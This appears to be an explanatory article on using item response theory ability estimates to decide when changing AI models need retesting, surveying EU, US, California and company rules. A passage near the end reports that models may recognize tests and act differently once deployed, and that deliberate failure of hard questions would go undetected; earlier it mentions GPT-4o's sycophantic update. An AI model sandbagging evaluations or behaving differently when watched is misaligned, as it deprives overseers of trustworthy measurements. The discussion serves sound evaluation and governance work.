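# Using latent ability estimates to decide on the release and monitoring of AI models that keep changing

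## What a latent ability estimate is and why changing models call for one

A latent ability estimate is a number that represents how capable an AI model is at some kind of task. Evaluators infer it from which questions the model gets right, adjusting for how hard those questions were. The ability is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The method comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, and exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL rely on it. Researchers have applied it to AI systems for about ten years, and the US government's testing centre for AI now uses it.

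The more familiar measure of capability is a percentage score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. (A "question" here is anything evaluators score as one unit, from a multiple-choice item to a many-step programming job.) Percentages work well for ranking models tested on the same questions. But regulators and auditors often need to compare versions of a model that changes over time. They may have tested it in March and want to know whether the version people use in October is more capable, even though some of the March questions are no longer usable.

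### How a model changes after release

Developers update models without renaming them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launching it in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests before launch. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it began to withdraw it three days after launch. This update changed the model's manner more than its capability, but changes in capability can reach users in the same way.

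A hosted model is also more than its weights, the parameters it learned in training. It runs with standing instructions, filters, retrieval systems, sampling settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that someone who later reads an audit therefore cannot tell which system the auditor examined. They collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months, using the same prompt each time, and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot that users take to be one frozen version, returned 37 different codes.

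Those codes show changes in configuration, many of which may not affect the model's answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked at the output itself. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and compared the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 sudden shifts, a little under one per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Many of the configuration changes that Ristea and Mavroudis saw therefore probably left the answers unaffected, although the two teams watched different months. Neither method measures whether a model became better or worse at anything.

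Many people besides the developer change open-weight models. Users create derivatives by fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own examples), merging the weights of several models into one, or compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance was largely intact at 4 bits and broadly damaged at 2, while the loss at 3 bits depended heavily on the task, method and model size.

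Compression can also affect models and abilities unevenly. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested compressed versions of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 bits the models lost almost nothing on multiple-choice medical tests. At 4 bits Med42-8B fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's rate of refusing harmful medical requests dropped by about a sixth. These are small models, and the sizes of their losses will not carry over to large ones. Compression to 8 bits is not always harmless either. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran it at 8-bit precision scored an average of 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test than the other thirteen.

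A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and take many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, with the same weights, solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. Changes to a scaffold can also lower performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints in 2026 to three changes in the surrounding software, including a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write less. The instruction alone lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

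It is unsettled how much the scaffold matters in general. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds, in which the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Even in that test, one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results, reporting that scaffolds barely change the ranking of models on some benchmarks but change it greatly on others. Evaluators cannot know beforehand which kind of benchmark they have, and a scaffold written next year may improve a model's performance beyond what it achieved with the scaffold used at launch.

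A launch test result remains true of the version tested, but it can't be assumed to hold for later versions under the same name. When a system keeps changing, a single ability estimate is "stale by the time it is reported", as Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*. One remedy is to track each version separately. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a capability scale on the assumption that a version never changes, so a name that starts pointing to new weights counts as a new version with its own ability. The change in a model is then the difference between two versions' abilities, which is meaningful only if both are on the same scale.

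### Why an average score misleads when the questions differ

Percentage scores are on the same scale only if the questions are the same, and over time they rarely are. Questions leak into training data, or become so easy that every model passes. Some testers cannot use a shared set of questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of hospitals, which cannot share patient data and so test models on different cases, and security testers, who adapt their attacks to each model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the company Artificial Analysis has re-based its widely used commercial index at least five times under the same name. The same models' new scores were typically between 56% and 88% of their old ones.

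Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by giving the questions numbers of their own. It is a family of response models, formulas that link a test taker's ability and a question's properties to the chance of a right answer. The simplest is the Rasch model:

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the ability of the AI model, and b is the difficulty of the question. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, θ − b is zero and the chance is 50%.

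Take a model with θ = 0.5 and give it a set of easy questions, all of difficulty −1. It gets σ(1.5), or about 82%, of them right. Give the same model hard questions of difficulty 1.5 and it gets σ(−1), about 27%. Nothing about the model has changed. An overseer who used the easy set in March and the hard set in October would report a collapse. Now add a weaker model with θ = −0.5:

| | Easy questions (b = −1) | Hard questions (b = 1.5) |
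|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (θ = 0.5) | 82% | 27% |
| Weaker model (θ = −0.5) | 62% | 12% |

If the weaker model happens to sit the easy test and the stronger one the hard test, the weaker one wins by 35 points.

Anyone who knows the questions' difficulties can undo the distortion by solving the formula for θ. A score of 82% on questions with b = −1 means that θ − b is 1.5, so θ = 0.5. A score of 27% on questions with b = 1.5 means that θ − b is −1, so θ is again 0.5. A mixed test works similarly. If a model gets 8 of 10 easy questions and 3 of 10 hard ones right, its most likely ability is the one at which the formula predicts 11 right answers in all, which is about 0.54. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, but it no longer depends on how many of them were easy.

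The difficulties themselves come from calibration: evaluators collect the answers of many models to the same questions and estimate difficulties and abilities together.

### Reading the scale: logits and odds

The unit of this scale is the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 82% chance of success means odds of about 4.5 to 1, or about 1.5 logits. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds equal θ − b, so ability and difficulty share a unit.

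According to *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, when two models face the same question, the first model's odds of answering correctly divided by the second's equal exp(θ₁ − θ₂), regardless of the question's difficulty. The two models in the table are one logit apart. Their odds are 4.48 and 1.65 on the easy questions and 0.37 and 0.14 on the hard ones, and both pairs have a ratio of e, about 2.7. The gap in accuracy, however, is 20 percentage points on the easy set and 15 on the hard one. On questions of difficulty −5 it would be less than one point, since both models would get nearly everything right.

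In the scaffold example, Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 45.9% to 55.4%. If all the tasks were equally hard, that rise would equal 0.38 logits, an increase of nearly half in the odds of success.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so evaluators fix the origin by convention, often at the average of the models they used for calibration. Differences between abilities are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 2 is not twice as able as a model at 1. Evaluators also can't tell what a model can do from an ability of 2 alone. They have to look at the questions with difficulties near 2.

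### Discrimination

The Rasch model treats all questions as equally informative. The two-parameter model drops that restriction:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Difficulty b still marks the ability at which success is an even chance. Discrimination a sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Picture two models, one half a logit above a question's difficulty and one half a logit below. If a = 2, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, and the question separates them well. If a = 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, and it takes many such questions to tell the two apart. A negative a means that stronger models do worse, which usually points to a fault in the question. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite one from a reading benchmark that asked why demand for rentals had decreased, when the answer on file explained an increase in demand for better housing. (For multiple-choice tests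 there is a three-parameter version as well, with a floor for lucky guesses, around 25% when there are four options.)

Studies disagree about which version fits language models better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as a correct answer, reports that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks and that statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Truong and colleagues found that the extra parameter did not improve predictions, probably because they had too few models to estimate it well. Both findings can be right, because questions may really differ in discrimination even when there are too few models to estimate the differences. Human exams have thousands of test takers, while AI benchmarks have thousands of questions but perhaps only one or two hundred models.

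Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information the answers give about ability, so when every AI model has answered the same questions, ranking them by percentage correct or by ability gives the same order. Under the two-parameter model, an answer to a sharply discriminating question counts for more. A gap of one logit also multiplies the odds by e to the power a, so the factor of 2.7 holds exactly only for questions with a = 1.

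### What has to be true, and what fine-tuning can break

Ability estimates from software are comparable across tests only if the data meet the conditions listed in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). Three of these conditions matter most for altered models.

The scale has to measure one ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 0.5 in both programming and biology, and fine-tuning on code raises its programming ability to 1.5. A test with equal numbers of programming and biology questions, all of difficulty 0, would now give an estimate of about 0.9, which is wrong for both subjects. The estimate would also change with the mix of questions, so it would no longer be independent of the test set, and that independence is the reason for using the method.

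Answers also have to be independent given the model's ability. Knowing that a model got question 7 right should not help predict its answer to question 8, beyond what it reveals about ability. Questions that share a passage or a prompt template violate this. Fine-tuning can introduce new violations. If it stops a model from producing the answer format that one group of questions requires, the model will fail the whole group. Ten failures with a single cause then count as ten pieces of evidence, so the estimate looks more precise than it is.

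Finally, each question's difficulty and discrimination must be the same for every model. Fine-tuning can do the most harm here, because training a model on leaked questions makes them easy for that model only. On ten hard questions of difficulty 1.5, the weaker model from the table, at −0.5, should get about one right. If somebody has trained it on the answers to five of them, it will get between five and six right, and the formula will return an ability of about 1.7, more than two logits higher than before.

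Compression also strains this condition, but less severely. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that a quantized model can keep its overall accuracy while many of its individual answers change. This can be consistent with the response model, because two models of equal ability, answering independently, would disagree on half of the questions that each has an even chance of getting right. But if the changed answers cluster, say in one subject or in long calculations, those questions have become harder for the compressed model than their calibrated difficulties indicate.

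A model that keeps no memory between sessions can answer the same question a hundred times afresh, whereas a person would remember it. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an evaluator can therefore measure the model's chance of success directly and check whether the formula describes it. But such a check covers only the models and questions used in it. A derivative trained on unusual data may resemble none of the models used for calibration, and the question properties estimated from those models are a guess for that derivative until somebody tests them.

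### From school examinations to language models

Classical test theory, the theory behind summarizing a test by its average score, goes back to Francis Edgeworth in 1888 and Charles Spearman in 1904. Its weakness, shown in the table above, was that scores from different tests could not be compared. Frederic Lord, an American psychometrician, worked on the alternative from the early 1950s, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. With calibrated questions, examiners could give people different questions and still report their results on one scale. This made computerized adaptive testing possible, in which a program picks each question to suit the test-taker's ability as estimated so far.

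Zhuang and colleagues trace how researchers gradually applied IRT to AI. In 2016 John Lalor and colleagues used it to estimate the performance of language systems, and Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues began using it to interpret experimental results. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to a leaderboard and found faulty questions. By 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues could reconstruct a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, from 100 well-chosen ones. Most of this work aimed to give researchers benchmarks that were cheaper to run or had fewer faulty questions.

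Truong and colleagues connected IRT to oversight in March 2025, writing that periodic assessment becomes essential for governance as the community adjusts more and more released models. A broad evaluation involves hundreds of thousands of questions and can take days or weeks for one model, so nobody will repeat it for every update. The usual shortcut is to average over a subset of the questions, but this mixes up the ability of the model with the difficulty of the subset. Calibrated questions separate the two, and in their experiments with 172 models far fewer questions were enough. Their argument that IRT reduces the work of evaluation is strong, but it is weaker for the altered models that prompted it, since fine-tuning can change how hard a question is for one model and not for the rest.

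## Which decisions depend on measured capability and what the rules require when a model changes

An ability estimate is worth making only if it could change a decision. In laws and company policies, six kinds of decision depend on capability. Developers decide whether to release a model, whether to limit access to selected users, and whether to add safeguards such as filters against requests for help with weapons. Authorities decide whether a model falls under a rule (designation) and whether to order corrective measures such as a recall. Both decide when to test again.

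| Decision | What it needs from a measurement |
|---|---|
| Release | A level: is the model below the point at which the policy forbids release? |
| Restricted release | A level, usually in one domain such as hacking |
| Stronger safeguards | A level, known early enough to build the safeguards |
| Designation under a rule | A level, or a comparison with the most advanced models |
| Retest | A detected change, or a sign that one is likely |
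| Corrective measures | A level and evidence of harm, or a change since the last decision |

A level is an ability measured against a fixed point on the scale, a comparison is the gap between two models, and a change is the gap between two versions of one model at different times. Comparisons are the easiest to get right. Suppose some questions leak between March and October, so that every model tested in October gets an estimate 0.3 logits too high. The gap between two models tested in October is still correct because the errors cancel. But a model whose true ability has stayed at 1.0 gets an estimate of 1.3, so it crosses a threshold of 1.2 and seems to have gained 0.3 logits since March. Levels and changes therefore need a scale that stays fixed between test rounds. A change also includes the random errors of two tests, so small changes take many questions to detect.

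Most of these decisions depend on more than ability, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one without them. For this reason, the EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, but the centre says the current safety benchmarks are still in development.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and full enforcement, including fines, began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to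 comply.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can then contest the presumption by arguing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

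That legal standard compares a model with the best models at the time, so a model's standing can change even when its ability doesn't. A model with an ability of 1.8 is close to the frontier when the best models are at 1.9 and far behind when they reach 4. Anyone using ability estimates in such a dispute has to test the model and its strongest rivals on the same scale at about the same time.

Three further articles set out how an inquiry can lead to a sanction. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to evaluate the model. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under Article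 93, the Commission may then request measures from the provider, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

None of the three articles contains a number. An ability estimate could help support a concern, but the AI Office would also have to explain how that ability leads to harm on such a scale. Article 92 does not tie evaluations to a model's launch, so the AI Office can evaluate a model that has changed since then.

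The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, adds two powers that bear on changing models. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. It may also reopen a closed case when there is "a significant change to the systemic risks" from the model. An overseer who has kept the scale intact since the first case can measure the change in ability, which will be harder to show if the old questions are no longer usable.

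### When the Code of Practice calls for a new evaluation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details of retesting. The Code is voluntary and gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk and describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter provides for evaluations at two levels of depth.

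Providers who sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a widening of user access, or new tools for the model. These lighter evaluations need not meet the Chapter's standards of rigour for full evaluations. A timeline by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows light evaluations early on, a full assessment before launch, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before the provider updates its Model Report. In that report, the provider explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

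A provider has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier justification. The Chapter gives examples:

- the model's capabilities have changed materially, through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use
- people use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems
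- a serious incident or near miss has occurred
- better evaluation methods have cast doubt on the old results

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model has not changed in capability, behavior or what it can access, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

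These provisions cover most of the ways a model can change after release, including changes to the scaffold that leave the weights unchanged. Their weak point is the word "materially", for which the Code sets no numerical threshold. The provider makes the first judgment and may get it wrong, as OpenAI did when it expected its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle. A short test on calibrated questions would be a natural lighter evaluation, because it could show with little effort whether an update needs a full assessment.

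To qualify for the exemption for unchanged models, a provider ought to show that any change in ability is smaller than a stated amount. This takes more evidence than finding no statistically significant change. Treating the two as equivalent would be a mistake, because a test with very few questions will find no significant change in almost any model.

The "similarly safe or safer" rule has the same difficulty, which matters more here because the rule also exempts the provider from having outside evaluators test the model. The new model must present no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that would raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. If the two models are equally able, chance alone will put the new one ahead on any given benchmark about half the time, so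 it will be ahead on none of five benchmarks only about once in 32 comparisons. A margin is needed to allow for this noise, but a wide margin lets a more capable model through, and the Chapter does not specify the width. Evaluators could instead combine the benchmarks for each domain into an ability estimate with a stated error, and say how large a difference they would tolerate.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

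Many changes come from people other than the original developer. The European Commission (2025) covers these changes in its guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Freshfields, a downstream modifier counts as a provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes they do when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

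The principle therefore concerns what the model can do, but the working criterion is compute. Suppose an open-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If someone trains all of its parameters on another 100 million tokens, the extra compute is about 1/150,000 of the original. Reaching the criterion would take about 5 trillion tokens. Yet 100 million well-chosen tokens could considerably raise the model's ability in one subject. Merging two models or improving the scaffold takes almost no training compute.

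The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without heavy obligations, according to its FAQ. A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the FAQ says each case will be assessed individually, so a modifier who greatly increased a dangerous ability with little compute might still count as a provider, though the FAQ's wording gives such a modifier little reason to expect this.

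The compute test does not apply to the original provider. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that any later development by that provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The law can therefore treat a long series of versions with different abilities as one model. This prevents a provider from shedding its duties by renaming an update, but an evaluator still needs a separate estimate for each version and a record of which version each estimate describes.

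### The US executive order

The US rules are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials. The decision concerns the level of ability in a single domain, which is close to the textbook use of an ability estimate. Because the process is classified, outsiders do not know whether it uses one.

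Designation has mild consequences. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and no later order appears to have changed this.

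CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finalized the framework in August but not released it. Public knowledge of its contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework excludes open models and defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. If that is right, an open-weight model could match a covered one on the classified benchmarks and still fall outside the framework, so measured ability alone does not determine designation.

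Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Test results describe the released model better when the developer makes fewer changes after the test, but testing late leaves less time to act on a bad result. Nothing in the order triggers another test after release.

Earlier agreements went further in this respect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quotes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests, and they did not include every frontier company.

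Critics have objected both to one-off testing and to secrecy. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governance needs ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, and that US public law already supplies the mandate and authority for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. A published set of hacking tasks would soon enter training data and might help attackers, but the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish how it sets the threshold, how large the error is and when it retests.

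### California's duty on substantially modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. That total includes the compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

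For most frontier developers, that report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how involved outside evaluators were. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. They must follow the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

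Large developers thus write their own retest rules and are legally bound by them. This can work if the rules are specific. For example, a developer could commit to a new assessment whenever a quick test shows a rise of 0.5 logits in a listed domain, enough to raise the chance of success on a question from 50% to 62%. A rule that applies "when we judge the changes to be significant" would be far harder to enforce. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model does not become a frontier developer unless their own training compute reaches the threshold, so the duty rarely covers derivative models.

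### What the companies' own frameworks say

Leading developers had rules for retesting models before any law required them. The early rules relied on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same performance from half the computation, it doubles effective compute. Companies revise their rules often, so the ones described below are from the versions named.

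Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but applied it to results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, and it extended the interval to six months. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how the model affects the analysis in the latest report.

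The December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required new evaluations after a twofold increase in effective compute. The April 2025 version drops that threshold and covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers changes in deployment that make an earlier report inapplicable, such as opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, and incremental updates with unexpectedly significant gains in capability. The last condition is hard to apply without routine testing, so in practice it calls for a quick test of every update and a thorough test of the few that stand out.

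Under its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework requires a new risk assessment for later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

All three companies have thus moved from multiples of compute towards judgments about capability. Capability is what matters, and rules based on it can in principle cover gains that come from a new scaffold. But most of the numerical thresholds are gone, which makes the rules harder to check. An outsider with access to the records could check whether effective compute had grown fourfold, but couldn't check whether a model was "significantly more capable" until somebody specified a scale and a size of difference.

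### Training compute in place of measured ability

The table sets the main triggers side by side.

| Rule | Trigger | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Training compute | Notification within two weeks, extra duties |
| EU, designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | Comparison of ability or impact | The same extra duties |
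| EU Code, lighter evaluation | Points that the provider defines | Time, compute, access or tools | A quick test |
| EU Code, report update | Earlier justification materially undermined | Change in ability or use, incidents, better methods | Full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
| EU guidelines, modifiers | More than a third of the original compute | Training compute | Modifier becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification |
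| US executive order | Threshold on classified tests | Level of cyber ability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| California, SB 53 | New or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | Compute for coverage, the developer's criterion for changes | Published report |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Time and change in ability | Risk report, or a discussion of the latest one |
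| OpenAI, April 2025 | New model, changed deployment or unexpected gain | Deployment conditions and change in ability | New evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Change in ability | New risk assessment |

Training compute mostly decides which models a law covers, while duties to retest a covered model depend more on capability. Compute works well for deciding coverage because a developer can forecast it before training begins, whereas ability cannot be estimated until there is a model to test. Compute also does not depend on the choice of questions or scaffold, and a model cannot lower it by answering badly on purpose. It gives companies legal certainty too, because small developers can tell without paying for an evaluation that the law does not cover them.

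Compute works much less well as a trigger for retesting. Better training methods produce the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher ability each year. Training compute also doesn't reflect gains made outside training, such as those from the scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on programming tasks. SB 53 partly addresses the problem of outdated thresholds by requiring California's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition of a frontier model needs an update.

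A sensible combination would use compute to decide who must take part and short ability tests to decide when a participant needs a full evaluation. The EU Code comes closest, with both a compute presumption and a lighter tier of evaluation, but it leaves the provider to decide when a light test result should lead to a full assessment.

### Who may test, and with what access

In the EU, the evidence can come from the provider, outside evaluators the provider appoints under the Code, or the AI Office and any experts it appoints. In the US framework, federal officials do the testing, and participation is voluntary. California leaves testing to the developers, and a large developer that uses no outside evaluators only has to disclose that.

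Independence matters most where a provider chooses and pays its evaluator. On July 15, 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Its summary, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, calls for evaluators free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and the AI Office says its current views may change.

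The implementing regulation is already in force for experts the Commission itself appoints. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. This flexibility is probably necessary because people who can test frontier models often learned how by working for the companies that make them.

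Evaluators also need adequate access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get too little model access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. It also notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The implementing regulation is far more specific about the Commission's own evaluations. The Commission can request the model's weights, its source code, the hosting infrastructure and any level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as speed, and the provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Outside evaluators under the Code have none of these powers and have to negotiate for access.

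A provider that hosts a model can also see the questions evaluators send to it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy to protect their held-out test sets, just as developers need it to protect their systems. This matters a great deal for ability estimates, because calibrated questions are expensive and a provider that trained on them would make them useless for testing its own models. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to have the provider switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent that the evaluation requires it. This protects a question bank against routine collection, but the Commission still has to trust or verify that the provider has complied.

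Even good access does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem now that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. If an evaluator spends a week with a model and reports that it solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, nobody can compare that figure with a threshold or with next year's result without a record of the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the difficulty of the tasks.

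A model's behavior can also make test results misleading. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may act differently once deployed. It concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. The warning mainly concerns models that appear safer than they are, but a model that deliberately failed hard questions would also distort an ability estimate. Those failures would count as lack of ability in the response model, and the standard statistics would not show that they were deliberate.

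California's approach relies on building up evidence over time. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so fast, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies are supposed to verify their claims. The report argues that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

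It also lists choices that California must still make in implementing the law, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail matters more for models that keep changing. If the state accepts a framework that leaves "substantially modified" vague, each developer can decide after an update whether it counted. If the state asks developers to name the test, the scale and the size of change that would trigger a new report, an outside evaluator could repeat the measurement and check the decision.

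## Choosing what to measure: one ability or several

Most of the rules above refer to a model's capabilities in general, so an overseer has to choose which ones to measure. A single overall estimate is easy to update and compare with a threshold. But it can be wrong for every subject it covers, as happened with the hypothetical model that improved at programming but not at biology. Psychometricians have standard ways to check whether a single estimate is enough.

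### How to test whether one number is enough

Factor analysis can check whether a single ability lies behind all the benchmarks. It starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If there is only one ability, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the others. Factor analysis explains the correlations between benchmarks by a few unobserved factors and gives each benchmark a "loading", which in the one-factor case is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if a programming test has a loading of 0.9 and a biology test 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at only 0.3, one factor is not enough.

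Fit indices summarize these mismatches over the whole table. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones, and analysts usually call a value below 0.06 a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and should exceed 0.95. To avoid mistaking noise for a factor, analysts can use Horn's parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than its counterpart does in at least 95% of random tables of the same size.

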